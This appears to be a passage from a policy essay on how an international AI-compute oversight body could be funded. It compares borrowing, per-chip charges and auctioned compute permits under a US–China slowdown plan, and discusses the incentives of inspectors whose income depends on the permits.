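Borrowing helps with early costs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write a 2026 plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, expects the first verification hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An oversight body that borrowed $3 billion for ten years at 4% would repay about $370 million a year. That would add about $9 to the registration fee at first and $21 after five years of a freeze, because the repayments would stay the same while the stock shrank. Lenders would want the members' guarantee, since few would rely on revenue from an industry the treaty is designed to restrain.

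A single charge of $75 per H100-equivalent at the start would raise the same $3 billion without interest. The owner of an H100 would pay 0.3% of the chip's price, and the single charge seems the better choice for hardware that has to be in place early.

### Auctioned compute permits

A cap makes computing scarce, which makes the right to compute valuable. A government could capture that value by requiring a permit for each new chip and auctioning a limited number of permits. Revenue could then rise as the cap tightened, whereas revenue from a fixed-rate levy would fall.

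Designers sell about 36 million H100-equivalents a year for an average of about $11,000 each. If the cap is 18 million and the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers would pay up to $22,000 per unit. A permit would therefore be worth the $11,000 difference, and the auction would raise $198 billion.

| Cap on yearly sales | Permit price (elasticity 1) | Auction revenue (elasticity 1) | Auction revenue (elasticity 2) |
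|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million (no restriction) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 27 million | $3,700 | $99 billion | $46 billion |
| 18 million | $11,000 | $198 billion | $82 billion |
| 9 million | $33,000 | $297 billion | $99 billion |

Even the $46 billion in the table is 23 times the upper illustrative budget, but all of these sums are rough because nobody knows how buyers would respond to such prices. Designers might also keep much of the gain. If Nvidia doubled its price as soon as the cap took effect, a buyer would have nothing left to bid for a permit. Auctioning the permits to designers would make them bid for the right to charge the higher price, but with so few designers the bidding could be weak.

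Governments would also have to avoid giving the permits away. Bornstein and Bedi, who propose cap-and-trade to make AI more efficient, note that most large carbon markets, including those of the EU, China and California, have handed out free allowances to discourage companies from moving. A common method, called grandfathering, bases each company's allowance on its past emissions. Applied to chips, it would give the five companies that own 71% of AI compute about 71% of the permits, and the oversight body would receive nothing.

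An auction has a clear advantage over taxing the profits that scarcity creates, because it collects money before the chips are installed. Gordon and Patel doubt that a windfall-profit tax would raise much money for years, because such profits are hard to capture in today's tax system.

The slowdown plan that Kokotajlo helped write is the most detailed proposal for such permits. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, recommends this "Plan A", in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries would cap growth at one doubling a year through compute cap-and-trade. The plan, as quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, would send the "majority of compute and robot permit fees" to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The dividend would start at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035. The US government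 would also pay an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults abroad, excluding China.

Paying the first dividend to about 270 million American adults would cost around $12 trillion, 6,000 times the upper illustrative budget. The figure assumes an economy growing by about 85% a year, and the scenario's writers give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance, 80,000 Hours reports. There is also a theoretical reason to expect permit revenue to grow. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that once AI can do all essential work, physical capital such as compute will become the bottleneck and earn most of the income.

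Plan A has no international agency that could receive a share. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check. A treaty with an oversight body would have to set aside part of the permit revenue for it, and a fixed sum per permit would be safer than a percentage because permit prices can collapse. In the EU's first carbon market, the price fell almost to zero in 2007 because governments had issued too many permits. A charge of $28 on each of 18 million permits would raise $504 million whatever the auction price, and members could keep the rest of the revenue. If the cap fell to zero, the charge would raise nothing, and the body would need the registration fee again.

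Plan A would also complicate a fee charged where chips are installed. To make a broken agreement less dangerous, it suggests building new data centers where the rival power could destroy them without starting a war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Mongolia would then owe the fee on American chips unless the treaty charged the owner's country. Destroying those data centers would suddenly remove part of the fee's base, though the agreement would already have failed by then.

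### Paying inspectors from the activity they restrict

With a fixed registration fee, an oversight body would lose $100 million, a fifth of the lower budget, if governments took its advice to scrap 8 million old chips. Even honest managers who expect layoffs may find reasons to study the question for another year before giving that advice.

A share of permit revenue would instead give the oversight body a financial reason to recommend a tighter cap. In the example with an elasticity of 1, tightening the cap from 18 million to 9 million would raise a 0.25% share from about $495 million to $743 million. Companies could then reasonably suspect that the body recommended a tighter cap for the money, even if its safety reasons were sound.

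Setting the budget before the rate removes most of this problem. Members would approve spending for several years at a time, based on the number of sites and the checks each one needs. The formula would then produce the rate, and any surplus would reduce the next year's fee. Removing 8 million chips would leave the body's income unchanged and add about $3 to the fee on each of the other 32 million. Some self-interest would remain, because a larger industry or an endless halt would justify a larger staff. The inspectorate should therefore not decide when it is safe to lift the halt.

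A separate trustee could also hold the levy and the reserve and pay the inspectorate a fixed amount each quarter. Assessed contributions alone could fund the panel that advises on FLOP thresholds and caps, so its members would have no stake in how many chips or permits companies bought.

None of this protects against governments' own interests, which would be much larger. A treasury that took in $198 billion a year from permits would be reluctant to support any change in the cap that reduced that revenue. Voters who received the dividend under Plan A would be reluctant too. If permits are part of the agreement, the treaty should require members to publish the technical advice on the cap before their finance ministries estimate how much each option would raise.
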